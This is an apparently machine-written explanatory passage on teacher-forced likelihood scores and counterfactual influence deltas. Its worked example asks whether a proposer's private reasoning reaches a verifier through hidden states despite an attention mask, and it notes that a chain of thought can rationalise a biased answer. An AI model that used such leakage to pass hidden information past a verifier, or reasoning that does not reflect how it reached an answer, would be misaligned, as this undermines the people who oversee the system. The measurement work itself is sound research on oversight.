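# Measuring influence between parts of a language-model system with teacher-forced likelihood

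## How a language model scores a fixed text

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. A chatbot uses those probabilities to write. Researchers can also use them to score existing text, by feeding the model a finished passage and reading off how probable each piece was, given what came before it.

Researchers use this kind of scoring to test whether one part of an AI system influenced another. Many systems now have several parts that pass text along. For example, one part may reason in private and another may check the conclusion, and it is often unclear whether the private reasoning affected the check. The test scores the same later text twice, once after the original earlier text and once after a substitute. A change in the score counts as evidence that the earlier text mattered, though the strength of that evidence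 depends a lot on how the scoring works.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often with the neighbouring space attached. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

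The prefix is everything the model has read up to some point. Given a prefix, the model outputs, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin use the prefix "So long and thanks for" and pretend that the vocabulary has only four words, so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real vocabularies run to 100,000 tokens or more, and nearly all of them get a probability close to zero at any one point.

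To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The new token changes the distribution for the next one. For example, adding "all" raises the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.77.

### From one token to a whole text

The chain rule of probability turns these single-token numbers into a probability for a text of any length. Write C for the prefix and T for the text to score, the target, with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. Then

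$$P(T \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid C, t_{<i})$$

where t with the subscript "<i" stands for the target tokens before the i-th. In words: take the probability of the first target token after the prefix, multiply it by the probability of the second token after the prefix and the first token, and carry on to the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, treat this as a definition. The model only ever supplies the probability of a single next token, so the product is simply what "the probability of this text under the model" means.

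Products of many numbers below one shrink very fast. A 200-token text in which every token has probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. It is never above zero, and it equals zero only if the model was certain of every token. Most people find positive numbers easier to handle, so they flip the sign and use the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher for less probable texts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6.

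A long text will nearly always have a higher total NLL than a short one, just because it has more tokens to add up. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, uses exactly this average as the score of a target:

$$\ell(C,T) = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|} \log p(t_i \mid C, t_{<i})$$

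Here |T| is the number of tokens in the target, and the result is in nats per token. Jurafsky and Martin warn that per-token averages are hard to compare between models that tokenize text differently. An influence test avoids this problem because it runs the same model on the same target both times.

### Teacher forcing

The formula conditions each token on the target's own earlier tokens, even where the model would have generated different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and it began as a training procedure. Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989), whose paper *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* is about an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time.

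Training a language model resembles a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, ran in the late 1940s and early 1950s. People guessed a hidden passage letter by letter. After a wrong guess, the player heard the right letter, wrote it down and continued from there, so every guess followed correct text. In training, the model gives its probabilities for the next token at each position, and the training program records the NLL of the correct token. It then adds that token to the prefix, even if the model favoured another. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the average NLL.

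The score in an influence test is the same quantity as the training loss, computed on a text the researcher cares about and without changing the weights. This kind of scoring is also common outside influence research. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), a paper on methods for changing single facts inside a model, describes the usual procedure. Researchers join the question and a fixed answer into one input, run the model once, and look at what it predicts at each position of the answer.

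Generation differs from teacher forcing because the model conditions each prediction on its own earlier output. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 86%, and every token after an error is conditioned on it. Under teacher forcing, an improbable token raises the NLL at its own position, and the model then predicts the next token from the text as given. Teacher forcing can therefore score any text, including one that the model would practically never produce.

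Bachmann and Nagarajan also describe a less obvious consequence. They built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the one that reaches a stated goal. Choosing the first step is hard, but a model that is shown the correct steps so far can find each later one by looking up the next point in the list of connections. They were worried about training, where the revealed steps let the model fit most of the answer without learning to plan. The same effect can occur when teacher forcing is used to compute a score. The early part of a target can make much of the rest easy to predict, in which case one or two tokens account for most of the NLL and the others add very little.

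Scoring a fixed text is also faster than generating one. Since the whole target is known in advance, one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a sequence, gives the log-probability of every token in it. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on this to keep its computation manageable. Generation needs a new pass for each token, because each step's input includes the token produced by the previous step. *PRISM* (2026) reports that, in a timing run on 256 maths problems, scoring fixed answers took 8.9 seconds and generating solutions with the same model took 556.7 seconds, although the generated solutions were also about twice as long.

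### Attention, masks and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in large ones. The vector at a position after any layer is called the hidden state at that position. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state.

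Most of the arithmetic inside a layer handles each position by itself. The exception is attention, the one operation through which a position takes in information from other positions. In their chapter on transformers Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified version:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors x at that position and all earlier ones. The weights α add up to one and are larger for tokens the model treats as relevant. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the output at "it" would give large weights to "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could refer to either.

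The condition "j ≤ i" prevents a position from drawing on later ones. An attention mask enforces this condition. The mask is a table that lists which positions each position may draw on, and the program sets the relevance score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero. The entire target is in the input, so without the mask the model would copy the next token and assign it a probability near one, making single-pass scoring worthless.

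Designers can block attention to other parts of the text as well as prevent the model from looking ahead. In the system that Lorup tested, a mask also stops one role from attending to the private reasoning of another, but this doesn't completely isolate the private text.

For example, Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank." If "street" replaces "pond", "bank" is still the same token and may sit at the same position. Its vector is identical at the bottom of the stack, before any attention has happened. But in the first layer, the position of "bank" draws on the earlier words, one of which has changed, so its hidden state changes too.

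Suppose the mask lets a later token attend to "bank" but not to "pond". In the second layer, the token takes in the hidden state of "bank", which already contains some trace of "pond". The information has moved in two steps, both permitted by the mask. Information only moves forwards this way, so changing a word never alters the hidden states before it. The trace is also lost if the hidden states are not kept. If someone ran the model again on only the visible words, without the earlier half of the sentence, the model would compute new hidden states with no trace of "pond".

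### Components, and one score by hand

A "component" here is any block of text with its own author or job. It can be everything that one role writes, a message from one agent to another, a block of private reasoning, or a single step in a longer argument. The definition is fairly loose because these systems divide up their text in different ways. The internal parts of the network, such as its layers, are not components.

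Private reasoning usually takes the form of a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A chain of thought often improves the answer, but it does not always show how the model reached it. Lorup cites earlier work showing that a chain of thought can rationalise a biased answer. This is one reason to measure how a reasoning block affects later text instead of taking its content at face value.

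Lorup's setting has two roles, a proposer and a verifier. The proposer reasons in private and then makes a public statement. The verifier reads the statement, reasons in private if the design allows it, and then responds.

For example, a visitor planning four bus rides might ask which ticket to buy when a single costs 3 euros and a day pass costs 9. The proposer privately calculates that four singles cost 12 euros, more than the pass, but publicly writes only "Buy the day pass." The verifier answers "Yes, cheaper overall".

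The word "cheaper" matches the private comparison, but the public statement never mentioned price. The verifier may have had access to the private block, or it may have attended only to the public words, whose hidden states retained some information about the comparison. It may also have worked out the comparison itself, which is easy because the question gives both fares. The transcript would be the same in all three cases.

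The likelihood test first scores the verifier's reply in its original position, after the question, the private block and the public statement. In this invented example, the reply has four tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities below.

| Target token | Probability | Negative log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| cheaper | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| overall | 0.9 | 0.105 |

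Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.324 for the whole reply. The last column adds up to 1.127 nats, which is the negative logarithm of 0.324. Dividing by four tokens gives a mean NLL of about 0.28 nats per token. More than half of the total comes from "cheaper". The comma and "overall" are almost certain given the words before them.

We can learn very little about the proposer's reasoning from an NLL of 0.28 alone. A short, conventional reply will get a low NLL after almost any sensible proposal, and a verifier that did the calculation itself could give "cheaper" just as high a probability. The value becomes informative when compared with the NLL of the same four tokens after a different private block.

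## Influence as the difference between two scores

To get the second score, researchers put a different private block in place of the original, leave everything else alone and score the same target again. The text before the target is the natural prefix if it contains the original block, and the counterfactual prefix if it contains the substitute. Lorup writes X for the private block, P for the public text after it, and X′ for a donor block, meaning a private block from another example:

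$$C_{\text{nat}} = [\text{context}, X, P] \qquad C_{\text{cf}} = [\text{context}, X', P]$$

The influence delta is the mean NLL of the target T under the counterfactual prefix minus its mean NLL under the natural one:

$$\Delta_{X \to T} = \ell(C_{\text{cf}}, T) - \ell(C_{\text{nat}}, T)$$

A positive delta means that the target was more probable after the original block than after the donor block, and a negative delta means the opposite.

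In the bus-ticket example, suppose the donor block comes from a conversation about boiling eggs. The question with the two fares, the public words "Buy the day pass" and the verifier's reply all stay the same. Suppose also that the swap changes the probability of only one token in the reply.

| Target token | Probability, natural prefix | Probability, counterfactual prefix | Rise in NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
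| Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| cheaper | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.303 |
| overall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The total NLL rises from 1.127 to 3.430 nats, and the mean per token rises from about 0.28 to about 0.86. The influence delta is therefore about 0.58 nats per token, or 2.3 nats for the whole reply. The reply was ten times as likely after the original block, with a probability of 0.324 against 0.032.

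The question still contains both fares under the counterfactual prefix, so a verifier that had simply compared them itself should have given "cheaper" about the same probability both times. The drop counts against that explanation. The drop doesn't show whether the verifier read the private block directly or picked up a trace of it from the hidden states of the public words, since both routes start at the block that changed. Some of the 2.3 nats may also come from the eggs, because the donor block has its own effects and the delta measures only the difference between the two blocks.

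The per-token average falls as the target gains tokens that the swap doesn't affect. If the reply ran to 40 tokens and the swap still affected only "cheaper", the total would stay at 2.3 nats but the delta would fall to 0.058. At 50 tokens it would be 0.046. This affects the influence rate, the share of tested cases whose delta exceeds some threshold. Lorup first counted every delta above zero and later only those above 0.05. Under the later rule, the ten extra tokens would change this case from influenced to uninfluenced.

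For this reason it often helps to look at single positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) defines a score shift for each token of a response, in order to measure the effect of role information in the prompt. In the notation used here, it is

$$\delta_i = \log p(t_i \mid C_{\text{nat}}, t_{<i}) - \log p(t_i \mid C_{\text{cf}}, t_{<i})$$

These per-token shifts add up exactly to the change in log-probability of the whole text, so a researcher can see which tokens account for that change.

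### Why the target stays fixed

*A Mechanistic Analysis* evaluates the same tokens after the same response history so that the change in the prefix is the only difference between the two runs. The alternative is to let the model write a new reply after each prefix and compare the replies. One problem with this is that the replies soon differ, and after the first different word, the model conditions every later word on different reply text as well as a different prefix.

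Sampling also adds noise. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden states instead of words. It alters one reasoning step and measures the effect on a fixed correct answer. It uses teacher forcing because generated answers can vary a lot between runs and a very short answer gives little to compare.

Scoring a fixed target also reveals shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.95 after the natural prefix and 0.90 after the counterfactual one. If the program always picks the most probable word, the answer is "yes" both times. If it samples at random, a researcher would need more than 400 answers after each prefix to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas teacher forcing gives both probabilities directly.

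The score can also detect the influence of content that the later text rephrases. For example, the proposer's private block could say that four singles cost 12 euros and the pass costs 9, without using the word "cheaper", and still make that word much more likely. A search for shared words would miss this. Lorup tried such a search, and also planted odd strings to see whether the verifier would repeat them, before turning to likelihoods. The method also requires no new generation, because the target already exists.

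The drawback is that the delta describes only one text. A model might give the observed reply a much lower probability after the donor block and still write something with the same meaning. Some evidence links likelihood shifts to changes in behaviour. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how an added statement changes the log-probability of a fixed response, and then lets the models answer freely. On one dataset, a false statement in the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy also fell when the added text was the model's own earlier answer, so the presence of extra text seems to matter as well as its content.

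### Scoring one constraint at a time

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, use the same comparison to train a model. Their prompts contain at least five constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. A small student model writes a response, and a frozen teacher model scores it once with the full prompt and once more for each constraint, with that constraint deleted. For constraint cᵢ and the j-th token of the response, tⱼ, the shift is

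$$\delta_{i,j} = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(t_j \mid \text{full prompt}, t_{<j})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(t_j \mid \text{prompt without } c_i, t_{<j})}$$

The response stays fixed, so only deleting the constraint can change the score, and the student doesn't have to generate any more responses.

In one example, a constraint that required the phrase "Hardware Components", among others, raised the log-probability of "Hardware" by 11.25, making the word about 77,000 times as likely. Another prompt specified a table of at most three rows, but the student never produced one. The largest shift in log-probability, −21.3, was on the word "These", which has no visible connection with tables. The teacher probably predicted that a table would begin at that point.

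A third prompt asked for a postscript beginning with "P.S.", and the student wrote "Postscript" instead. The constraint lowered the log-probability of the token "Post" by 6.65 and raised that of "script" by 8.96. These shifts largely cancel, leaving a total of only +2.3 for the whole word. A likely explanation is that the constraint led the teacher to favor "P.S." over "Post", but once "Post" was in the context, the constraint made "script" the natural continuation.

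These numbers describe the teacher's predictions, so they don't show what led the student, a different model, to write the words. A test of influence inside a running system should score the target with the model that produced it, or at least a close copy.

Deleting one item at a time can also miss the influence of redundant items. Suppose two constraints both imply that the answer should be in French, and that some French word has a log-probability of −5 with neither constraint and −1 with either or both. Deleting either constraint alone leaves the log-probability at −1, so the two shifts add up to a combined effect of 0. Deleting both together gives a combined effect of 4. Adding each constraint separately to a prompt without the other gives a shift of 4 each time, for a combined effect of 8.

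Zheng and colleagues show that deleting constraints one at a time, deleting them all at once, and adding them separately would give the same total influence if constraints acted independently. On 15,450 examples, the sum of the single deletions differed in sign from the all-at-once deletion on 31.9% of tokens. The choice of method affected training much less. Student models trained with single deletions averaged 51.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for all-at-once deletion and 48.7% for separate addition.

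Redundancy can mislead an influence test in the same way. If the proposer's public statement repeats everything in the private block, swapping the block may barely change the score, even though the same swap would have changed it a lot if the statement had been vaguer.

### Variants of the comparison

Researchers can remove the upstream block or replace it:

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}} = \ell([\text{context}, P], T) - \ell([\text{context}, X, P], T)$$

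$$\Delta_{\text{replace}} = \ell([\text{context}, X', P], T) - \ell([\text{context}, X, P], T)$$

Removing a block measures the effect of having it rather than nothing, while replacing it measures the effect of having it rather than another block. These effects can differ greatly. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2027) studied agents that send each other internal vectors instead of text. They compared the receiver's predictions with the real message, with no message, and with a message the sender produced for a different problem. For the larger of their two models, Qwen3-8B, removing the message consistently changed the first predicted token far more than replacing it did. Most of the removal effect therefore came from the presence of a message, regardless of its content.

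*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) rebuilds the prompt in seven versions for each decision in a game between two agents, including one with no message, one with a fixed dummy text, one that presents the agent's own words as the partner's, and one that presents the partner's words as the agent's own. Comparing these versions can separate the effect of the words from the effect of attributing them to a partner.

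A further choice is whether to score only the observed token or the whole distribution. Write p for the model's distribution over next tokens at one position of the target under the natural prefix, and q for the distribution under the counterfactual prefix. The log-ratio uses only the observed token t:

$$\delta = \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The KL divergence covers every token v in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability under the natural prefix:

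$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m, which makes it symmetric and keeps it below about 0.69 nats:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Suppose that only three words are possible at the third position of the verifier's reply. "Cheaper", "good" and "sensible" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the natural prefix, and 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38 under the counterfactual prefix. The log-ratio for "cheaper" is 2.30, the KL divergence is 0.83 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.14. If the verifier had written "good", the log-ratio would be −0.64 but the divergences would be the same. The KL divergence is the average of the three words' log-ratios, weighted by their probabilities under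 the natural prefix.

The log-ratio can also be zero when the divergences are not. If the swap left "cheaper" at 0.5 and only exchanged the probabilities of "good" and "sensible", the log-ratio for the observed reply would be zero at that position. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* averages the KL divergence over the answer tokens, while Zhang and Emu use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, both at the first token and along a fixed continuation.

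The sign of the log-ratio shows whether the original block supported the observed text or counted against it, which a divergence can't show because it is never negative. But a positive log-ratio shows only that the block made the text more likely, not that it did so for a good reason. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) scored fixed solutions with either correct or misleading feedback on the answer added to the prompt. If the sign showed whether a token helped towards the right answer, the two kinds of feedback should mostly have shifted probabilities in opposite directions. Of the shifts that were significant with correct feedback, 72.2% to 76.3% were also significant, and in the same direction, with misleading feedback. Only 10.5% to 13.6% were significant in the opposite direction.

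Averaging signed shifts can hide a strong influence, because shifts of +2 and −2 average to zero. Unsigned measures can't cancel, so even random numerical differences between runs push their average above zero. To account for this, Zhang and Emu repeat identical runs and use the differences between them as a noise floor.

### Earlier versions in translation and games

Much of this method comes from machine translation. Translators often need the previous sentence. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", the German for "it" should be "sie", because "Kirche" is feminine. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* and report that a model with access to the earlier sentence still wrote "es". They wanted to measure how much such models used their context in general, not only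 for a few known problems such as pronouns.

Their measure is conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI). For a source sentence X, a translation Y and surrounding context C, it is

$$\text{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H_q(Y \mid X) - H_q(Y \mid X, C)$$

where each H is a cross-entropy, which they estimate as the average NLL of the reference translations under the model q. This is the removal form of the influence delta, averaged over a test set and counted per sentence instead of per token. It extends an earlier measure from Bugliarello and colleagues (2020), which compared a translation model with a separate language model that never saw the source sentence.

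Fernandes and colleagues used a single model for both terms, because with two models, a difference in architecture, training or random seed could be mistaken for an effect of context. They also varied the amount of context during training so that the model could handle short and long contexts. The first sentence of context brought the largest gain, and each further sentence added less. To check the measure, they compared the scores of individual examples with whether a model chose the right German pronoun only when it had the context. The correlation was modest, at about 0.37.

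*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the formula to single sentences and words, under the name P-CXMI:

$$\text{P-CXMI}(i, y, x, C) = -\log \frac{q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, C)}$$

This is the per-token shift from earlier in the section, where the change is a removal. The researchers trained models to translate talks from English into 14 languages and looked for words with high scores. One came from translating "I don't" into Turkish, which needs the missing verb, "know", so the translator has to take it from the previous sentence. The paper also notes that the measure would work for any language model that conditions on some input. Testing influence between components is one such use.

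Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, later added a comparison with random context. For a German translation model, CXMI was +0.014 with the correct preceding sentences and −0.320 with random tokens of similar length. Because the correct context barely helped on average and the random tokens did a lot of harm, a replacement test on this model would produce a large delta, nearly all of it due to the substitute.

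A separate line of work began with agents that learn to play games together. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a reward for influencing each other. In one version, each agent sends a symbol from a small fixed set, and the others receive it on the next turn. To measure the influence of agent k's message on agent j, the program works out how probable each of j's possible actions would be after the real message and after the alternatives. The alternatives are averaged, with likelier messages counting for more, and the reward is the KL divergence between the real case and this average:

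$$c = D_{\text{KL}}\Big[\, p(a^j \mid m^k, s^j) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde m} p(a^j \mid \tilde m, s^j)\, p(\tilde m \mid s^j) \Big]$$

Here a is j's action, m is the message k actually sent, m̃ ranges over the messages k could have sent, and s is what j can see. The calculation also has to hold j's internal memory fixed, because earlier events could otherwise affect both the message and the action.

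With a small set of symbols, researchers can average over every alternative. There are too many possible paragraphs to do this, so language-model researchers use one or a few donor blocks instead. Jaques and colleagues also found that influence was sparse. An agent's influence exceeded its own mean on fewer than 10% of time steps, and the listeners ignored most messages. Averaging over all time steps would understate the strength of such a channel at the moments when it mattered.

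### Influence, information and attention

A message can carry information without having any influence. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that at least one message would change another agent's behaviour, compared with an empty message.

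In one study, pairs of agents learned to play simple games in which each agent picks an action and a table of payoffs sets both rewards. The payoffs changed every round, and the agents could exchange symbols before acting. The messages looked meaningful, since in the smallest games the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was about 0.20, compared with 0.001 for random messages. But changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of the smallest games and in more than 99% of the largest.

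The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training, so that no agent could learn anything from another. The link between messages and actions was just as strong. It arose because the networks used the same internal layers to choose both, and it almost vanished when actions and messages were chosen by separate networks. The messages were also of little use to the agents, which could predict each other's actions nearly as well from the payoff table alone.

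A message can also change what the receiver does without containing anything specific to the problem at hand. In Zhang and Emu's tests on a set of competition maths problems, messages about a different problem raised the accuracy of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by 8.3 percentage points over no message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) remarks that positive listening is easy to satisfy, because a single message with any effect is enough. The size of a delta and how often it exceeds a threshold are more informative than whether it is nonzero.

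Attention weights are also a poor substitute for an influence test, because a model can attend heavily to something that makes no difference to its output. Lowe and colleagues saw something similar in much simpler networks without attention. The input weights for messages were about as large as those for the payoffs, even though the agents mostly ignored the messages.

Mohammed and Niculae found a different mismatch in a translation model that had trained only on single sentences. They gave it five sentences of context and used a method that traces contributions through the attention layers. On a test of German pronouns, the context accounted for almost 90% of the contributions, more than in a model that had trained with context. But on ordinary talks, the same context lowered the log-probability of the correct translation, with a CXMI of −2.1. The model was responding to the context, but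 the attribution score did not show that the response was harmful.

Tokens can also influence text that gives them an attention weight of exactly zero. In Lorup's system, the mask hid private tokens from the verifier, but replacing them still changed the likelihood of the verifier's text through the public statement's hidden states.

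## What the average difference equals in information theory

An influence delta can be negative even when the private block had an effect. If the verifier in the bus-ticket example had written "good" instead of "cheaper", the log-ratio would have been −0.64, even though the two distributions were the same. Averages are easier to interpret than single deltas, and under the right conditions they equal standard quantities from information theory.

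### From single deltas to the KL divergence

Take one natural prefix and one counterfactual prefix, and consider the total delta D, which adds up the shifts of all target tokens instead of averaging them:

$$D(T) = |T|\,\Delta_{X \to T} = \log \frac{P(T \mid C_{\text{nat}})}{P(T \mid C_{\text{cf}})}$$

Suppose the model itself writes the target after the natural prefix, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability. Each text T then occurs with probability P(T | C_nat), so the expected total delta is

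$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sum_T P(T \mid C_{\text{nat}}) \log \frac{P(T \mid C_{\text{nat}})}{P(T \mid C_{\text{cf}})} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid C_{\text{nat}}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid C_{\text{cf}})\big)$$

This is the KL divergence again, but between distributions over whole replies instead of single tokens. It can't be negative, because log z is never more than z − 1:

$$-\mathbb{E}[D] = \sum_T P(T \mid C_{\text{nat}}) \log \frac{P(T \mid C_{\text{cf}})}{P(T \mid C_{\text{nat}})} \le \sum_T \big(P(T \mid C_{\text{cf}}) - P(T \mid C_{\text{nat}})\big) \le 0$$

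where the sums run over the texts that are possible after the natural prefix. The expected delta is zero only if the two prefixes give every reply the same probability.

Large negative deltas are also rare under these conditions. The chance of a total delta of −a or lower is at most e⁻ᵃ, which is about 5% for a = 3. If a tenth of the total deltas in a large dataset fall below −3, the targets probably came from somewhere other than the scored model.

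An experiment usually has one target for each of many prefixes, so the mean total delta estimates the average KL divergence across those prefixes. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that such estimates are noisy and can be negative by chance. At each position, they replace the observed token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, then add up these divergences along the sampled text. The expected value stays the same, the variance is never higher, and the result can't be negative.

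The identity holds for total deltas but can fail when each delta is divided by the reply's length. Suppose the model writes either a one-token or a ten-token reply, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 after the natural prefix and 0.9 and 0.1 after the counterfactual one. The total deltas are −0.59 and +1.61, which average +0.51. Per token they are −0.59 and +0.16, which average −0.21, and a KL divergence cannot be negative. Lorup's per-token mean could therefore be read as the KL divergence divided by target length only if all targets had the same length.

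### Targets from another source

If the targets come from some other distribution R, the expected total delta is a difference between two divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_R[D] = D_{\text{KL}}(R \,\|\, P_{\text{cf}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(R \,\|\, P_{\text{nat}})$$

P_nat and P_cf are the model's distributions over replies under the two prefixes. If R is P_nat, the second term is zero, which gives the identity above. Otherwise the average can have either sign, depending on which distribution is closer to R.

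Ordinary sampling settings are enough to cause this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that several common settings change the model's distribution before the program picks a token. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. In the notation of *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023), a temperature of τ raises every token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. As τ approaches zero, the most probable token gets all the probability.

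Suppose the model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after the natural prefix, and 0.8 and 0.2 after the counterfactual one. The KL divergence is 0.10. At temperature zero the model always writes "yes", so every delta is log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29, and the average has the wrong sign even though the block influences the output. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result.

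Scoring under both prefixes with the temperature used for sampling makes the expected delta equal the KL divergence between the temperature-adjusted distributions. Top-p is harder to correct for because it may exclude the observed token under the counterfactual prefix, which makes the delta infinite. Lorup doesn't state a sampling temperature, so the reported mean deltas can't safely be treated as KL divergence estimates.

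A gold answer (a reference answer taken as correct) also comes from outside the model, which is how Mohammed and Niculae could get a negative CXMI for a translation model. The same applies to a target written by another model. Zheng and colleagues, for example, had a teacher model score a student model's responses.

### Averaging over donors

So far, the donor block has been fixed. Averaging over many donors brings in mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps to predict another. For a private block X and a target T it is

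$$I(X;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}\right]$$

where p(t) is the probability of the target averaged over all the blocks that could have come before it. Mutual information is zero if the block and the target are independent.

Suppose the context and public text are the same in every case, so that they can be left out of the notation. Let the donor X′ be an independent draw from the same distribution as the original block. Adding and subtracting log p(t) splits the expected total delta into two parts:

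$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t \mid x')}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t)}\right]}_{I(X;T)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(t)}{p(t \mid x')}\right]}_{L(X;T)}$$

The first part is mutual information. In the second, the target and the donor are independent, because the model wrote the target after a different block. Palomar and Verdú (2008), in *Lautum Information*, study this quantity and name it by spelling "mutual" backwards, which happens to give the Latin for "elegant". Mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of X and T to the product of their separate distributions, and lautum information is the same divergence with the two swapped:

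$$I(X;T) = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{XT} \,\|\, p_X\, p_T) \qquad L(X;T) = D_{\text{KL}}(p_X\, p_T \,\|\, p_{XT})$$

Palomar and Verdú illustrate the difference with a gambler who uses side information to bet on a roulette wheel. If the information is relevant, using it optimally raises the growth rate of the gambler's wealth by the mutual information. If it is unrelated to the outcome and the gambler bets the same way, the growth rate falls by the lautum information. In an influence test, the original block corresponds to the relevant information and the donor to the unrelated information. The average delta is the sum of the gain from the original block and the loss from the donor.

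The average difference therefore overstates mutual information. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) arrived at the same average in *CLUB* while looking for a way to train networks to reduce mutual information. They proved that it is an upper bound and that it equals mutual information only if the two variables are independent. They also showed that the bound can fail if the scoring model only approximates the process that produced the targets.

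### A binary example

Suppose the private block is A or B with equal probability, and the target is a single value, 1 or 0. The model writes 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The donor is also A or B with equal probability, so it matches the original half the time.

| Case | Probability | Total delta (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Donor is the same block | 0.50 | 0 |
| Donor differs, target is the likelier value after the original | 0.45 | +2.197 |
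| Donor differs, target is the less likely value | 0.05 | −2.197 |

The average delta is (0.45 − 0.05) × 2.197 = 0.879 nats. Over both blocks together, each target value has probability 0.5, so the two parts are

$$I = 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.368$$

$$L = 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511$$

More than half of the average is lautum information. Palomar and Verdú prove that lautum information is at least as large as mutual information in this kind of two-valued channel, though mutual information can be larger in other cases.

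The gap widens as the effect gets stronger. With two equally likely blocks, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the choice between them, which is log 2, or 0.693 nats, but lautum information has no upper bound. If the probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001, mutual information would be 0.685 nats and the average delta would be 3.45. A few donors that make the target extremely improbable can therefore dominate an average.

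Researchers also tend to exclude the original block when choosing a donor. In the first version of the example, this exclusion would double the average to 1.76 nats. With N equally likely blocks, it multiplies the average by N/(N − 1), which is close to 1 when N is large.

### Estimating mutual information alone

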